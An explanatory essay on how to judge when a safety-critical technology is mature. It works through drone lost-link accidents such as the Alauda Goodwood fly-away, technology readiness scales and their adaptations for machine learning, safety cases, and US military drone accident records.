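# When a Safety-Critical Technology Is Mature: Known Failures, Installed Fixes and the Time It Takes

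## What it means for a safety-critical technology to be mature

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Flight controls, railway signalling, nuclear reactors and radiotherapy machines are examples. The best are now extremely dependable. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which means a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

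A safety-critical technology is mature when people know how it fails, have installed fixes on the systems in service, and have operated those systems under real conditions long enough to show that the fixes work. How long this takes is open to dispute. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who studies how people work with automation, cites drones as a technology that needed about thirty years.

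Maturity differs from safety. A mature technology can still carry a high risk, but its operators know roughly how high the risk is and where it comes from. Engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. The National Academies committee defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate for that use. The tolerable level for an aircraft in military service differs from that for the same aircraft in commercial service, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would.

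### A drone that loses its radio link

The other basic terms are easiest to learn from a single case, a drone flown by radio by a pilot on the ground. In *N JO 7110.724* (2016), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notice to US air traffic controllers, the uplink carries commands to the aircraft, the downlink carries its status back to the pilot, and a lost link is the loss of that connection. Much depends on the connection because nobody on board can take over, as the FAA had already noted in *N 8900.227* (2013).

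A lost link is a failure mode, a particular way in which a system can fail. A failure mode need not involve a broken part, as when a car's camera works but its software doesn't recognise a pedestrian. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise when a system works as intended but faces a situation it can't handle. A mitigation is a design feature, procedure or training measure that makes a failure mode rarer or less harmful. The usual mitigation for a lost link is a preprogrammed response, such as flying back to the take-off point or landing automatically. Exposure is the amount of operation over which one counts failures, here flight hours. The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which the makers intend the system to work.

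On 4 July 2019 an Australian company, Alauda, flew a 95 kg electric drone before about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how the pilot realised about 65 seconds after take-off that he had lost control. A colleague operated the kill switch, a separate radio device that should have stopped the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to roughly 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from the nearest building. It hit nobody. The investigators could not establish the exact cause because the drone carried no flight recorder, but the company concluded from its own inquiry that the drone had lost its signal, probably because of wrong radio settings.

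### The steps of a safety assessment

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a fairly fixed order, which the National Academies committee sets out in eight steps. Three cover the written requirements, the detailed design and the certification papers. The other five are the core of the method, and we can learn something about each from Goodwood.

The engineers begin by looking for hazards, asking what could go wrong, what would cause it and what would follow. Alauda had to give the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its flights would be safe enough. Alauda's hazard table had 22 entries, including radio link failure, but it omitted an unresponsive kill switch and a fly-away, in which the drone keeps going.

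Next they rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. Alauda gave 16 of the 22 hazards the worst severity rating, "catastrophic". Link failure was one of them, but Alauda rated it "improbable", meaning very unlikely to occur. The company had no measurements to support that rating. It did not know the failure rates of the components on its flight-control board and had not drawn up a fault tree, a diagram that traces how small failures combine into a large one.

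Then they choose mitigations until the remaining risk is tolerable. Alauda offered a radio survey of the flight path, a high-power link with a backup, and the kill switch on its own frequency. The CAA could see that the aircraft had little redundancy and asked for more room between the display and the audience, which produced a buffer zone 45 metres wide. Some school physics shows how many assumptions that zone rested on. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at height *h* falls for √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is flying at speed *v* and someone needs *t* seconds to react, it travels

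*d* = *v* (*t* + √(2*h*/*g*)).

If a drone loses power while flying at the permitted height of 20 metres and speed of 11 metres per second, it falls for about 2 seconds and travels 22 metres horizontally. That left the crew 2.1 seconds to notice the failure and cut the power. Under Alauda's written procedure for a lost signal, the pilot would call "dark" over the radio, the spotters would check for people below, and the pilot would try to regain the connection before calling "kill". On the day, the drone reached 25 metres per second. At that speed it would have travelled 50 metres during the fall even if the crew had cut the power instantly.

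The next steps are verification, which checks that the builders built the system correctly, and validation, which checks that it serves its purpose. The crew had verified the kill switch, in a sense, by using it successfully on the ground before take-off, but nobody had validated it where it would matter. The previous day's signal survey left it out, and because the switch had no return channel, the crew could not know whether it was still in contact until they needed it.

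Monitoring then continues for as long as the system operates. On 3 July, Alauda's other drone had landed hard after losing power. The company did not report the accident, although the rules required it to, and moved the control box from the damaged drone into the one that flew the next day.

### Three conditions for maturity

A company can finish most of this paperwork before its machine has flown an hour. For the technology to be mature, three conditions have to hold together:

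- the failure modes are known;
- the mitigations are installed, that is, in place on the systems in service and checked there;
- exposure under real conditions shows that the mitigations work.

A workable reading of the condition on failure modes is that continued operation has stopped revealing serious failures of a new kind. The condition cannot require knowing every failure mode, because nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete.

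The operating time needed to support a safety claim depends on the claim, and is hard to judge by intuition. If failures arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). The Goodwood pilot, the only person in the company with authority to fly drones of this size, had 18 hours on the type. The company said it had never lost control of the aircraft before. But a machine that went out of control once every 100 hours on average would have an 84 per cent chance of flying 18 hours without doing so. At the customary 95 per cent confidence, 18 hours without a failure rule out only rates worse than about one failure in six hours. To claim a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours from flying experience alone, an operator would need about 300,000 hours without any.

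Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following written rules, does badly on all three conditions. Engineers can check a conventional part against a written specification, but a learned part's specification is its training data, which never cover every possible input. The National Academies committee points out that 5 per cent counts as an excellent error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while existing safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because one figure is for mislabelled pictures and the other is for failures of a whole subsystem, which can keep working despite many wrong labels if its designers expect them. The committee recommends designing for such errors. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again.

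A learned component needs a way to detect inputs unlike anything in its training, and testing this detector is a harder problem. Its builders can try it only on unfamiliar inputs they already have, and they must assume that these resemble the ones to come. The National Academies committee found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The committee concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

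### Four states of a hazard

A hazard can be unknown, known but without a remedy, remedied only on paper, or remedied in service and checked. Different parts of the lost link problem are in different states, and there is an example of each.

An unknown hazard is one that the people responsible for a system have not thought of. In March 2025 a drone called the Phoenix Wings Orca shut down in flight and fell into a wood in Warwickshire. The AAIB traced the accident to a software bug combined with a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots' controllers. The safety pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" when the aircraft took off. An engineer who had planned for a broken link could easily have missed the possibility that the two controllers would disagree. Some hazards are unknown only to the people responsible for a particular system. Alauda's hazard table did not include fly-aways,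 although the AAIB regularly receives reports of them.

For a time, the effect of a drone's lost link on other air traffic was a known hazard without a remedy. Controllers need to know where a drone will go after it loses its link. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE, makers and operators used different preprogrammed responses, which made the drones' flight harder to predict. Even if each drone had its own mitigation, controllers had no common procedure to rely on.

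A hazard is remedied on paper once someone has worked out what to do and written it down. RTCA, a US standards body, has published guidance called DO-400 for civilian drones that lose their link. *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, from the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, explained that the FAA still had to consider the document formally before it could become official. After Goodwood, the investigators recommended guidance on radio surveys, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority responded with guidance that operators should consider the integrity of the control link and describe their contingency measures for losing it. The recommendation now has the status "Adequate - Closed", which doesn't show how many operators have since surveyed their links. A written remedy can also be wrong. For a fly-away, Alauda's operations manual told the crew to "invoke return to home", a function the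 aircraft did not have.

A hazard is remedied in service when the aircraft in use have the remedy and someone has confirmed that it works on them. For a lost link, confirming this would mean deliberately cutting the link at the edge of the flying area and at working speed, then recording what happens each time the link fails in ordinary use. Confirmation matters because an installed function can fail when it is needed. The AAIB describes a DJI Matrice M600, a commercial drone, that reverted to manual flight after an error in its satellite positioning and compass. By the time the pilot realised that the drone was not responding to the return-to-home command, it was out of sight, and it drifted until it struck the roof of a house.

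A known mitigation is one that engineers have worked out and shown to help, whether or not anyone has fitted it. An installed mitigation is in place on the systems in service and has passed its checks there.

### Demonstrations, certificates, wide use and clean records

A demonstration is weaker evidence of maturity, though people often treat it as conclusive, because it shows only that a system can work on an occasion its makers chose. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that demonstrations should not replace testing. She distinguishes a relevant environment, such as a sunny and well-marked road, from a realistic one that includes snow, low sun and faded lane markings. The two are a single step apart on NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness, and the difference is easy to overlook. Before the Goodwood demonstration,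 the CAA asked for a private flight, and the company replied that its 30-minute slot left no time for one.

A certificate or permit records an authority's judgement of a system on a given date, and is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The CAA exempted Alauda from the normal flying rules the day before the accident, without having met the company or examined its drone. It relied on documents in which Alauda said the drone had passed the Australian regulator's airworthiness assessment. That regulator told the AAIB it had made no specific assessment of the drone.

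Wide use by itself is also weak evidence that a technology is mature. Britain had over 106,000 registered drone operators by August 2020, yet research the CAA publicised in 2019 found that 26 per cent of drone owners had lost a drone. Battery loss, poor signal or a technology failure accounted for 51 per cent of the lost drones. Wide use gives failures more chances to appear, but this helps only if somebody collects the failures and corrects the design.

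A low accident count may reflect little flying, poor reporting or luck. The hard landing of 3 July would have been left out of any official count if a worse accident had not followed. The Goodwood accident injured no one, but the wind was light that day, and a stronger wind could well have carried the drone over Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people.

### Maturity in one place and not in another

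Evidence that a system is mature applies to that system in a given operating domain, and a change in either can invalidate it. Alauda's safety case relied on its record in Australia, where its drones had flown with a transmitter power of 1 watt. British rules allowed far less, and at Goodwood the transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth as much, which the company had used on only one previous flight. The AAIB expected even this to reach across the airfield, so the lower power may not have caused the accident. But the Australian flights were no longer enough to show that the radio link would hold. The same problem affects drones in general, on a larger scale. According to *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, US rules keep small drones below 400 feet and apart from conventional crewed traffic, so their flight hours there are weak evidence of how safely drones would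 fly among airliners.

Changes to the system can be less visible than a new airfield. Cummings gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, where new control software went into an aircraft type with more than fifty years of service and people still treated the whole aircraft as proven. Replacing a self-driving car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, means recalibrating and retraining the software that combines the sensors' data.

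A system's surroundings can also change while the system stays the same. The National Academies committee describes medical imaging software that was trained on data from patients at a university hospital and makes more errors at one that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas. On public roads, new kinds of vehicle appear within the operating domain. The committee therefore wants engineers to keep detecting such changes, collecting data on them and retraining the system. Each retraining produces a somewhat different system, so its operators have to gather part of the evidence again.

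## Readiness scales and their limits for AI

Engineers often report maturity as a single number, the technology readiness level (TRL). Cummings traces the scale to NASA in the 1970s, when the agency wanted a common way to judge how close a proposed technology was to use in space. The scale had seven levels at first and now has nine. The US Departments of Defense and Energy and the Federal Highway Administration have since adopted it.

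| Level | What someone has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work |
| 4 | Validated components, or a rough assembly of them, in a laboratory |
| 5 | Validated them in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system in a relevant environment |
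| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the environment where it will operate |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Proved the actual system in successful missions |

People argue most about the step from level 6 to level 7, which moves from a relevant environment to the operational one (Cummings calls it "realistic"). A vacuum chamber on the ground is a relevant environment for a spacecraft part, but it leaves out much of what the part will be exposed to in space.

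### The case for waiting until level 7

US law generally requires a weapons programme to demonstrate its critical technologies at level 6 before full development begins, though officials can waive the requirement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, recommends level 7. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2017), a test under operating conditions is the better indicator because it also shows how the environment affects the technology. Only 7 per cent of the 45 programmes that GAO assessed had begun development with all their critical technologies at level 7. An earlier GAO assessment of 62 weapon systems put the share at 16 per cent.

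Cummings cites GAO on the cost of going ahead too early. She says the auditors found that, for military technologies assumed to be at level 7 but actually at level 6, 60 per cent of the cost growth came after production began. GAO's figure covers all 78 major US weapons programmes, whatever their readiness level. Costs grew by $77.7 billion between the start of a programme and its critical design review, by $90.7 billion between that review and the decision to start production, and by $253.6 billion, or 60 per cent of the total, afterwards. The auditors thought this last increase might mean that programmes had entered production without a working integrated prototype, but they added that some of the growth might come from decisions to buy more units.

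Cummings then asks whether the driverless car industry could withstand "a sixty percent or more cost growth", mistaking a share of the cost growth for the rate of growth. The confusion may have started with GAO, whose report in one sentence describes the $253.6 billion as a 60 per cent increase over the original estimates. By the report's own totals, the increase was about a quarter.

The same report compares cost growth across 19 programmes that predated a 2009 reform of weapons buying. Nine had started development with immature technologies, and their development costs grew by almost $35 billion. Five had started with nearly or fully mature technologies, and theirs grew by $1.6 billion. The other five did not report. GAO warned that this was a limited set. The nine include the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier, so part of the gap reflects the size of the projects. Because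 the auditors grouped "nearly mature" and "fully mature" programmes together, the comparison can't show whether level 7 is better than level 6.

Cummings also mentions a study of 37 weapon systems in which poor understanding of technology maturity had a significant effect on delays. That study, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), did link technology maturity to schedule, but Cummings leaves out that it found no link to cost. Greater design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was associated with smaller overruns in both. Preliminary results had shown a much stronger link between technology maturity and cost. *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012) fitted a curve to 32 systems grouped by maturity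 and reported an R² of 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit) for cost growth up to the design review. A curve through a few group averages can fit that well even when individual programmes vary widely.

Katz's dissertation of the same title found that following GAO's guidance on technology was associated with smaller delays, but it found no evidence that the Defense Department's own guidance affected delays or costs. If the department's guidance called for level 6, as the law does, this is some support for waiting for level 7.

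Other causes matter at least as much. GAO found in 2015 that cost and schedule growth was often more directly related to a lack of systems engineering, the work of defining what the whole system must do and checking whether it can. In 2020 GAO reported that programmes that had released 90 per cent of their drawings or tested an integrated prototype by the critical design review had 30 to 40 percentage points less schedule growth than those that had not. All of this evidence concerns money and time, and a programme can deliver an unsafe aircraft on schedule. It therefore supports level 7 as a rule for managing a budget, but not as a test of safety.

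### Cummings's argument of 2021

Cummings first objects to the scale's vocabulary. The definitions refer to components, models, prototypes and breadboards (trial circuits), but never use the word "software". She gives the example of the F-35, which officials had judged to be at level 9 before it ran into long and costly delays, partly because of immature software testing. In 2017, 41 of the 54 current and future programmes that GAO assessed identified software development as a high-risk area, and 11 planned to start production before their software was finished.

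She also argues that a system is only as ready as its least ready part. She puts the Boeing 737 MAX's airframe at level 9 and its new control software at 5 or 6, so the whole aircraft was at 5 or 6. The lowest score is an upper limit on the system's readiness, since parts that work separately can still fail when combined.

The third objection is to the phrase "final form" in GAO's definition of level 7. In 2021 the makers of driverless cars were still changing their lidars, radars and cameras, so Cummings doubted that either the hardware or the software that depended on it was in final form. Under a strict reading of the definition, a system that is regularly retrained would never reach level 7. Its makers could freeze the design to qualify, but they would then have to leave its known faults unfixed.

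She placed driverless cars at level 6. Companies had shown impressive prototypes in Arizona and California, but the cars could not work reliably in bad weather or on poor roads. The rating depends on where the cars are meant to operate, and she had in mind the mass market in all weathers. If a company intends its car only for the dry streets of one suburb, those streets are the operational environment, and the same demonstration could put the car at level 7.

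The score rested on a theory of machine learning that is best read as a view of its time. Cummings distinguished bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses experience to fill in what the sensors miss. Top-down reasoning lets a driver recognise a stop sign half hidden by leaves. She ranked driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping in lane is a skill, stopping at a sign follows a rule, recognising the hidden sign takes knowledge, and sorting out several conflicting signs takes expertise. She thought machine learning did well only at the skill end of this ranking. One of her examples was a 2017 collision in Las Vegas between a lorry and a driverless shuttle. The lorry driver backed up slowly and expected the vehicle behind to make room, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle could not reverse and had no rule for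 the situation. She held that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning and would continue to lack it for the foreseeable future.

That claim now looks too strong. Companies have since run taxis without drivers in several American cities, and language models routinely make use of context. In a small example, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, had a language model rate the readiness of engineering theses. Its assessment of a thesis on robot vision included the caveat that the real-world test had used a single object and the result might not generalise, which is a judgement about context. It still rated the work at level 7. Reliability remains a problem in military systems too. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, list brittleness among the main obstacles. A brittle model works well on inputs like its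 training data but fails on others, and it is hard to predict where.

Cummings's case for better testing does not depend on her theory. Even if a car can usually identify a hidden sign, someone still has to measure how often it is wrong.

### What the nine levels leave out

The scale is a poor measure of the three conditions for maturity: known failure modes, installed mitigations and enough exposure. No level requires a list of failure modes, so a team could in principle reach level 9 without knowing how its system fails.

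Level 9 does call for successful operation, but it gives no amount of operation and no acceptable accident rate. As with Alauda's flight hours, a short clean record rules out only high failure rates. At 95 per cent confidence, *n* independent missions without a failure leave open any failure probability up to

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After one successful mission this limit is 95 per cent, and after ten it is 26 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 successful missions. An agency that flies a spacecraft design once or twice has to accept such weak evidence, but a carmaker doesn't, because its product makes millions of trips.

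The definitions also leave out the people who run the system. Another 500 hours of practice for the Goodwood pilot would not have changed his drone's TRL. The definitions don't provide for updates either. A level records what a team has already achieved, so a manufacturer can send new steering software to a million cars overnight and still describe them as TRL 9.

NASA intended the scale for comparing proposed technologies, and a rough ranking is enough for that. The scale becomes misleading when a company or an official cites a 9 as evidence of safety.

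### Scales made for machine learning

Researchers have tried to fix the scale for AI. Lavin and colleagues proposed ten Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, numbered 0 to 9, which Vasquez and colleagues describe. A project begins with theory, moves on to experiments with sample data and benchmarks, and must work on noisy real-world data at level 4. At level 5, researchers hand the project over to product developers, and many projects fail at this point. To move up a level, a team must pass a review by people from several disciplines, who judge only the work it has completed.

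Lavin and colleagues' scale also covers updates, which the original scale ignores. It lets a project move back down the levels, which they call a switchback. If a deployed component needs rework, it returns to a lower level and climbs again with new evidence. This deals with Cummings's worry about final form, because a system can keep changing as long as its rating follows the changes. At level 9, a team has to watch for drift, such as a shift in the incoming data that makes the model less accurate, and have a process for retraining.

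Browne and Bailey, who work at the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, are concerned with military systems. They keep the idea of staged readiness and add five criteria, each with a minimum standard that a system has to meet before deployment:

- alignment, meaning that the system stays within its commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement;
- justified confidence, or test results good enough for the use in question;
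- governance, which includes version control, a way to shut the system down and channels for reporting faults;
- data readiness, meaning training and test data that represent the mission;
- human readiness, which covers training, procedures and whether operators trust the system too much or too little.

The list fills several gaps in the TRL scale, including operator training, but its standards have not yet been written. For justified confidence, Browne and Bailey say a 5 per cent error rate may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. For alignment, they suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no breach of certain constraints. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 scenarios without a breach rule out only breach rates above about 1 per cent, and only for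 scenarios like the ones tested. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is impossible and that thorough testing may take thousands of simulated missions.

Vasquez and colleagues wanted a scale that a computer could apply to a written description of a project. In their classifier, one language model looks for the most realistic setting in which the project has shown results and gives a level from 1 to 9. Six others each search for a particular kind of gap, such as poor data quality or doubts about the legal right to use the data. Each sets a ceiling of 9 if it finds no gap, and 6 or 4 if it finds one. Ordinary program code then combines the answers:

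ℓ\* = min(ℓ, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, ρ),

where ℓ is the level from the first model and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the ceilings. The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field without a certificate and 9 for everything else. A final model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it. The formula is Cummings's rule about the least ready part, extended to data and law.

The paper tested its classifier on ten master's and doctoral theses. A single language model using the original technology readiness level (TRL) definitions gave an average of 4.7. With TRLs adapted for AI, the same model gave an average of 6.2, and two theses rose from 4 to 7. The full panel averaged 4.5 and found at least one problem the single model had missed, an admission in Spanish that the validation data were unbalanced. There were no expert ratings to check the levels against, and the paper does not claim they are accurate.

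Two of the classifier's design choices would be wrong for a safety-critical system. It sets no ceiling for data quality if a description doesn't mention it, and if one of the six models returns a garbled answer, the software treats that as "no gap found". Both are reasonable ways to avoid marking down a student thesis unfairly, but a safety engineer would want missing evidence to count against the system.

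None of these proposals comes with evidence that a higher rating predicts safer operation. To get that evidence, researchers would have to rate systems before deployment, follow them in service, and compare accidents per hour or per mile across the ratings. The closest results measure agreement between raters or between scales. Vasquez and colleagues mention an earlier language-model assistant that matched expert ratings exactly for four of eight prototypes. They also mention case studies by Browne and colleagues in which commercial products at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on an AI scale. The case studies show that the two scales measure different things, but not which scale, if either, predicts fewer accidents.

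### Safety cases

A readiness level gives a conclusion without the reasoning. The main alternative is the safety case, like the one Alauda had to submit before Goodwood. Engineers also call it an assurance case, especially when it covers more than safety. *Trusta* (2023), a paper on software for building such cases, lists uses in aerospace, the car industry, defence and banking.

A safety case starts from a single claim about the whole system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general form of this claim for AI, which is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle. "Defined scope" limits the claim to an operating domain, and "throughout its lifecycle" means that it must hold after every update. Those who write the case then divide the main claim into smaller ones until each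 rests on evidence such as a test result or an analysis.

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they think current practice is too forgiving. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they argued that every step should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. Anyone who doubts a step writes the doubt into the case as a "defeater", which the case's writers must either refute or openly accept as a remaining risk. The writers must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, they may have measured that a car stayed in its lane for 10,000 kilometres of testing. To conclude that it will stay in its lane on any motorway, they need a reason to think that the test roads represent the rest.

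Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe three ways assurance of AI can fail. It can address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They compare AI with aviation, where they report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from the safety requirements themselves, because engineers had overlooked or misjudged a hazard. None has come from a failure to verify that the system met those requirements.

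Both parts of the work are difficult with AI. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so can't list the hazards, and no one understands a learned model well enough to check it in detail against a specification. The remaining methods are random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that these "deliver very low confidence". Most of the company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on tests of this kind, followed by adjustments to the same model.

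Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a guard around the learned component, meaning a separate, simpler device that checks the component's behaviour while it runs and that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In lane keeping, for example, a guard could sound an alarm when the car gets too close to the line, but it has to locate the line first, and if it uses the same camera as the learned component, anything that hides the line from the camera will disable both. A second source, such as a detailed map with satellite positioning, would help, though they warn against assuming that two components fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If one in ten of the first component's failures has a cause that also disables the second, both fail together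 about once in 10,000 uses, which is a hundred times as often.

A safety case can repeat its writers' mistakes, and Alauda's left out the hazard that occurred. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers of the method. Like the readiness scales, it also lacks follow-up studies. Civil aviation's record supports the engineering process as a whole, but nobody can say how much the written argument contributes. Unlike a TRL, though, a safety case gives critics something to examine. An experienced drone investigator who read Alauda's table could have asked about fly-aways.

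### One lane-keeping function, scored twice

Lane keeping steers a car between painted lines while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. Cummings noted in 2021 that lane keeping was already standard on many cars and used it as her example of a skill well suited to automation. Its TRL is 9 because customers use the finished product every day. On the stricter scale of Vasquez and colleagues, it would drop to 8 if the maker had no monitoring in place.

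The function meets the first of the three conditions fairly well. Engineers know that snow, worn paint and low sun can hide the lines from the camera, and that drivers stop paying attention. Cummings describes deaths in Teslas running Autopilot, a broader driver-assistance system, where the drivers had not realised that the car still needed their judgement. It is less clear whether serious new failures have stopped appearing, and a new camera or software version could introduce more.

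The verdicts start to differ on the second condition. For most of these failures, the mitigation is the driver. An instruction in the manual to keep watching the road counts as installed only if the maker has checked that real drivers notice when the steering disengages and respond in time. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, its wheels reach the line in 1.8 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel can probably correct the drift in that time, but one who is reading a message probably can't. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and sounds a warning could help, if it is fitted to the cars in service and someone has tested it there.

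Cars have driven many kilometres with the lane-keeping function on, but the totals are easy to misread because drivers correct most of the function's mistakes before anyone records them. Suppose the function loses track of the lane lines once every 1,000 kilometres and drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 such failures. The car then leaves its lane once every million kilometres, but that rate describes the function and the driver together. To judge the function alone, the maker has to count the drivers' corrections, with separate counts for rain, snow and worn paint.

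So a function at level 9 could pass the three-part test on well-marked motorways with an attentive driver, provided the maker had checked the driver's part and kept those counts. The same hardware and software could fail the test on a snowy road. Without the driver, the function in this example would leave its lane once every 1,000 kilometres, even with the equipment unchanged.

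## How US military drones failed, and what fixed them

Cummings's thirty-year figure is based partly on military drones. In an interview with Inside Unmanned Systems, *Five Good Questions*, she said that the US Department of Defense had been working out the details since 1990, and that thirty-odd years "seems about right". She had seen much of this herself, first as a Navy fighter pilot and later as a researcher who sat beside drone crews in their trailers. In the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2026, she described the military's experience as a warning to robotaxi companies. According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she drew five lessons, about communication delays, control design, workload, training and planning for emergencies. The accident records support most of them. They also show that on several types of drone the engine or another part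 failed more often than the crew did, a problem that isn't on her list.

### How crews flew the aircraft

A remotely piloted system consists of an aircraft, a control station on the ground and a crew. A direct radio link is enough while the aircraft is near the station, but beyond the horizon the signals have to go through a satellite.

Cummings (2010), in an essay for the Harvard National Security Journal, distinguishes two ways of using the link. In manual control, the pilot steers continuously with a stick and rudder, as in a cockpit. In supervisory control, the pilot steps in only occasionally, for example to set a new altitude, much as a driver does with lane keeping. US forces used both, sometimes in the same flight. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a study for the FAA, describes how each type of drone was controlled.

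The Army's Hunter, a drone weighing about 730 kg, needed two pilots, who flew it in turn. An external pilot stood beside the runway and flew the take-off by eye, using a control box much like those used for model aircraft. An internal pilot in the control station then took over and set altitude, heading and airspeed with knobs. An external pilot flew the landing, and a hook under the aircraft caught cables stretched across the runway.

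The Army's smaller drone, the 150 kg Shadow, had no external pilot. A launcher threw it into the air, the crew directed it through computer menus, and an automated system landed it. The crew could not see the landing, even through a camera, so an observer outside had to tell them it had landed before they stopped the engine. In both Army systems, a second person in the station worked the camera and other sensors (Manning, Rash and colleagues, 2004, *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*).

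Air Force pilots flew the Predator much like an ordinary aeroplane, with a joystick, rudder pedals and the picture from a nose camera with a 30-degree field of view. The Air Force's Global Hawk, which weighed 12 tonnes and had a wingspan of 35 metres, instead followed a programmed plan from the first taxi to the landing while its crew monitored it. Writing and checking a plan took three to five weeks, and negotiations over targets and routes could begin 270 days before the flight.

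### What Williams counted

Williams asked the safety centres of the Army, Navy and Air Force for everything they had on drone accidents. He sorted the accidents into broad categories, mainly human factors, maintenance and aircraft failure, and some accidents fell into more than one. He then divided the human-factors accidents by the kind of problem, such as a poor display or a mistake in procedure. He based these classifications on the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety-centre staff and his own judgement.

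| Aircraft | Period of the records | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 1989–2004 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow (Army) | 1989–2004 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), plus 6 (25%) from the landing system |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 1986–2002 | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 1999–2003 | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 1999–2003 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

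Aircraft failures were involved in more accidents than human factors were on three of the five drone types, though on the Hunter the difference was one accident. The Global Hawk had only three accidents, too few to show a pattern, and Williams could not classify one of them.

The rows are not strictly comparable. For the Air Force, Williams had only Class A mishaps, the most serious class, then defined as those causing a death or permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $1 million in damage. The Navy's list included less serious mishaps, each with only a brief description. Most drones were too cheap to justify a full investigation, and until shortly before the study the Army had classed its drones as vehicles and handled their accidents as vehicle accidents.

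Flying time is also missing for every drone except the Pioneer, so the table can't show which drone was safest. The Pioneer had flown a little over 20,000 hours and had 239 mishaps, or about one for every 85 hours in the air.

### Why the human share ranges from 17 to 60 per cent

Aviation Today reported two official figures that seem to contradict each other. The Defense Department's 2003 reliability study attributed 17 per cent of drone mishaps to human error. An Air Force study completed in March 2005 found human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps from 1994 to 2003, or 60 per cent.

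The results probably differ partly because the studies used different definitions of a human cause. The Air Force team reassessed old records with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers operator mistakes, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and decisions higher up in the organisation. Under HFACS, an accident can be attributed to both a broken part and a human factor. The human share will usually be lower in a study that assigns each accident one main cause.

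A Navy accident shows how much identifying a cause can depend on judgement. In November 2000 a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet, but its altimeter read 2 feet because ground handlers had damaged its antennas. When the crew commanded a landing, the helicopter descended 2 feet, its software registered a landing, and the engine shut down. One reviewer could blame the handlers and another the antennas or the software.

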